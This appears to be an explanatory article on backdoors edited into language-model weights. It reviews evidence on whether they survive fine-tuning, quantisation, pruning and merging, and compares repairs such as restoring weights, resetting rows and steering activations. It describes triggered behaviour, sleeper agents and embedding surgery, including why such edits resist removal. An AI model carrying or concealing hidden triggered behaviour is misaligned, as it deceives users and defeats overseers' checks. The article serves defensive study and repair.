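In a tied model, the trigger's row is also an output row, so it gets the gradient $p_t h$ wherever the trigger is not the next token. That gradient is tiny for a rare token, but Adam can still move the row noticeably because it rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. The row moves mostly away from the average hidden state. This may happen to disturb the trigger, but it doesn't specifically change whatever part of the row activates the backdoor.

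Triggered edits elsewhere in the model are similarly protected from further training. An edited output row receives a normal gradient on ordinary text if it gives its target token a normal probability there. For a neuron in the last block, the gradient on the writing vector $v$ is proportional to the neuron's activation. In the earlier example, the gate produced 5.99 with the trigger and −0.015 without it, so ordinary text would give a gradient about 400 times smaller, other things being equal.

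LoRA fine-tuning usually freezes the embedding and output projection, so the planted token in the tokenizer-transplant experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues often survived it.

### The first survival experiment

In 2020, Kurita and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in a pretrained model would survive fine-tuning on clean data. They used BERT to judge film reviews, detect toxic posts and filter spam. The triggers were five rare strings, such as "cf" and "bb", which were meant to make the model label a text positive, harmless or not spam, depending on the task.

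They replaced each trigger's embedding row with the average of the embedding rows for ten words associated with the target label, a step they called embedding surgery. They then trained the whole model on poisoned examples with a method meant to reduce conflict with later fine-tuning. The table shows how often the trigger produced the target label after the user's fine-tuning. The ranges cover attackers with the user's training data and attackers with only similar data.

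| Task | Clean model, usual settings | Poisoned model, usual settings | Poisoned model, higher learning rate and smaller batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.2% | 100% | 50–63% |
| Toxic posts | 7.3% | 97–100% | 82–100% |
| Spam | 0.4% | 58–61% | Not reported |

On film reviews, accuracy on clean texts was 92.2–92.4%, compared with 92.9% for the clean model, so a user would have had little reason to be suspicious. The backdoor was harder to hide in spam detection, where the score on clean emails fell noticeably, from 99.0 to 68.8, when the attacker had only similar data. Ordinary words could also serve as triggers. Five company names, including Airbnb and Nvidia, made the model classify every negative film review as positive.

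The most relevant result for direct edits comes from embedding surgery without the poisoned training. At the higher learning rate, the replaced rows alone still flipped the classification of 30–39% of negative film reviews, compared with 6.3% for a clean model. Kurita and colleagues expected fine-tuning to change the rows of rare triggers very little because their gradients would be close to zero. The backdoor could still weaken because fine-tuning changed the layers that use those rows.

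Small changes to the training settings usually had little effect on the full attack. Adding weight decay or replacing Adam with plain gradient descent left its success rate on film reviews at 100%. Raising only the learning rate, from 0.00002 to 0.00005, lowered the success rate to 65% and reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Kurita and colleagues suggest that a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down could be an effective countermeasure. It seems to be only a partial one, since at least half of the triggered film reviews in their tests still got the wrong label.

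The experiment used BERT classifiers, which are small by current standards and don't use an output projection over the vocabulary. It therefore supports the argument for untied embedding rows, but it doesn't test an edit that makes a model write a particular token.

### Quantisation, pruning and merging

Quantisation is unlikely to remove a strong always-on edit. In the earlier example, the edited output row had a length of about 1.13, and 4-bit rounding changes a row by roughly 10% of its length. If the rounding errors are uncorrelated with the hidden state, they move the target's logit by only about 0.1, while the edit raised it by 15. This estimate covers only rounding in the output row, and rounding in the transformer blocks can also change the hidden state.

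A triggered edit may depend on more precise values. Tanveer took three edited models that wrote the marker "PWNED" before rounding and rounded their weights. In a separate test, Tanveer removed 1% of the models' weight rows, chosen for low activity.

| Edited model | After 8-bit rounding | After 4-bit rounding | After removing 1% of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Partial marker | No marker | Full marker |
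| Llama-3.2-3B | No marker | No marker | No marker |
| Phi-4-mini | No marker | No marker | No marker |

These results are weak evidence that quantisation is a remedy. The test used one rounding scale for each whole matrix, whereas common tools use a separate scale for each small group of weights. With a single 4-bit scale, every weight smaller than one-fourteenth of the largest in its matrix becomes zero. That could stop the model from writing the marker simply by ruining the model, and Tanveer did not establish that the converted models remained useful.

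Conversion can also make a model more dangerous. In 2024, Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed that a model could appear harmless at full precision and become harmful after a widely used form of quantisation. This is another reason to test the exact file that users will run.

Merging dilutes an edit when the other model has a clean version of the same row. Averaging the edited model equally with the reference checkpoint halves the vector added to an output row, which roughly halves the rise in the target token's logit. If the full edit raised the token's probability from 0.00001 to 97%, the halved edit raises it to about 1.8%. The token no longer fills the text, but it is still about 1,800 times as likely as it was before the edit.

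Averaging can weaken an edited neuron more, because the neuron's update depends on the product of its two reading vectors and its writing vector. If the clean neuron's vectors are negligible, averaging halves all three, which reduces the update to about one-eighth of its original size in the earlier gate example. The trigger could still work if the original edit was strong enough to withstand this reduction.

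### Repairing a model

The table lists the repairs from most to least reliable. The first two are preferable whenever a reference checkpoint exists.

| Repair | What it needs | What it can damage | How to test the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the authentic release | The developer's files | Any useful changes by the uploader | Compare hashes with the developer's |
| Restore the changed weights | A reference checkpoint | The fit between old rows and newly trained blocks | Compare weights and logits with the reference |
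| Reset a suspect row | The location of the edit | The model's use of that token | Check the token's average logit and its use in sentences |
| Fine-tune | Varied clean texts and computing power | Skills that the texts don't cover | Repeat the running tests, with the trigger if known |
| Prune | Ordinary texts for measuring activity | Rarely used skills | Compare written answers and try known triggers |
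| Steer activations | A suitable direction and extra code | Any answer the model gives | Compare with random directions and read the answers |

#### Replace or restore the weights

Installing the authentic release removes the whole edit, including any parts the checker hasn't found. If the uploader's fine-tuning was valuable, it is safest to repeat it from the authentic weights. If an agent has already run the suspect model, new weights don't undo commands it has executed or recover passwords it has sent out, so those need separate attention. Microsoft also advises repeating the comparison with the declared base after every update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

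A checker can restore only the changed weights by copying the original rows or neurons back from the reference model. This works well when the weight difference is small and accounts for every change. If a rank-one edit was made on top of legitimate fine-tuning, the checker can subtract the edit and keep the fine-tuning. In a model with tied embeddings, restoring a token's shared row repairs both its input embedding and its output weights.

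Experiments on a related problem support this approach. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons in models before and after "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The methods that scored best acted like a backdoor and made certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). In some models, restoring a small group of changed neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect.

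Other unlearning methods spread their effects more widely, so restoring a few neurons is a good repair when the change is concentrated. Even then, the largest differences may not account for the whole backdoor. The random-neuron comparison is worth copying. If restoring ten suspect neurons stops the behaviour and restoring ten random ones doesn't, the checker has probably found at least part of the cause.

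#### Reset a row without a reference

Setting a suspect output row to zero may seem the simplest repair, but it gives the token a logit of zero in every context. If the other logits are mostly negative, the token could then rank first everywhere. A better repair for an always-on edit is to remove the excess average logit, $E$, that the comparison with token frequency revealed:

$$w_t' = w_t - \frac{E}{\lVert m \rVert^2}\,m$$

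Here $m$ is the average hidden state. In the toy model, $E = 12$ and $\lVert m \rVert^2 = 18$, so X's row changes from $(2.5, 0, 0)$ to about $(-0.17, -0.67, -0.67)$. X's logit returns to −2 in both contexts, although the row differs from the original $(-0.5, 0, 0)$. In a real model the correction will be uneven because hidden states vary in how closely they follow the average.

This formula does not change a triggered edit whose added vector is perpendicular to $m$. The checker can instead replace the whole row with the average row of tokens of similar frequency. That removes the added vector but also most of what the row encodes about the token. The loss hardly matters for a reserved token, but if the token is an ordinary word, the model may then use it incorrectly. Similarly, replacing a suspect trigger's embedding row stops the model from processing that token properly.

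Setting $v$ to zero removes a suspect neuron's entire effect. This should do little harm if the neuron was dormant before the edit. If the neuron was useful, the checker should see a change on ordinary texts.

#### Fine-tune or prune

Fine-tuning on varied clean texts can correct an always-on edit if the training includes the output projection. It is much less reliable at correcting an edit that activates only on an unknown trigger. Zeng and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning persisted through further safety training.

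If the checker knows the trigger, training on triggered prompts with normal answers produces a strong gradient against the faulty behaviour. The repaired model might still respond to variants of the trigger, so the test set should include some that were not in the training data. To find a classifier's trigger, Kurita and colleagues tested each word in the vocabulary and plotted how often it changed the label against how common it was. The planted triggers stood out clearly for film reviews and toxic posts, but less clearly for spam.

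Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on ordinary text, so it could remove a backdoor edited into dormant neurons. However, Zeng and colleagues point out that a neuron's small effect on ordinary predictions doesn't show that a given pruning rule will remove the backdoor. The rule may rank other neurons as less active, or the edit may lie elsewhere, like the Phi-2 edit that survived Tanveer's pruning.

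#### Steer the activations

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations as it runs. It does not change the edited weights, so the backdoor remains for anyone who loads the model without the steering code.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters (*Ghost Hunt*, November 2026). They built one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting sleeper agents (models with hidden triggered behaviour), without using the triggers. It worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models.

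A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who downloads a model wouldn't know the trigger. Finding the trigger from the model's internal activity is difficult even for someone who knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

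*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that the activation vectors related to backdoors consistently differed from those behind undesirable behaviour without a trigger. This may be why a general direction fails, since pushing against bad behaviour in general could miss the mechanism that the trigger activates.

Steering can also harm a model's written answers, and Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss this harm. Anyone who tries steering should therefore compare full answers with and without it, on both ordinary and triggered prompts.
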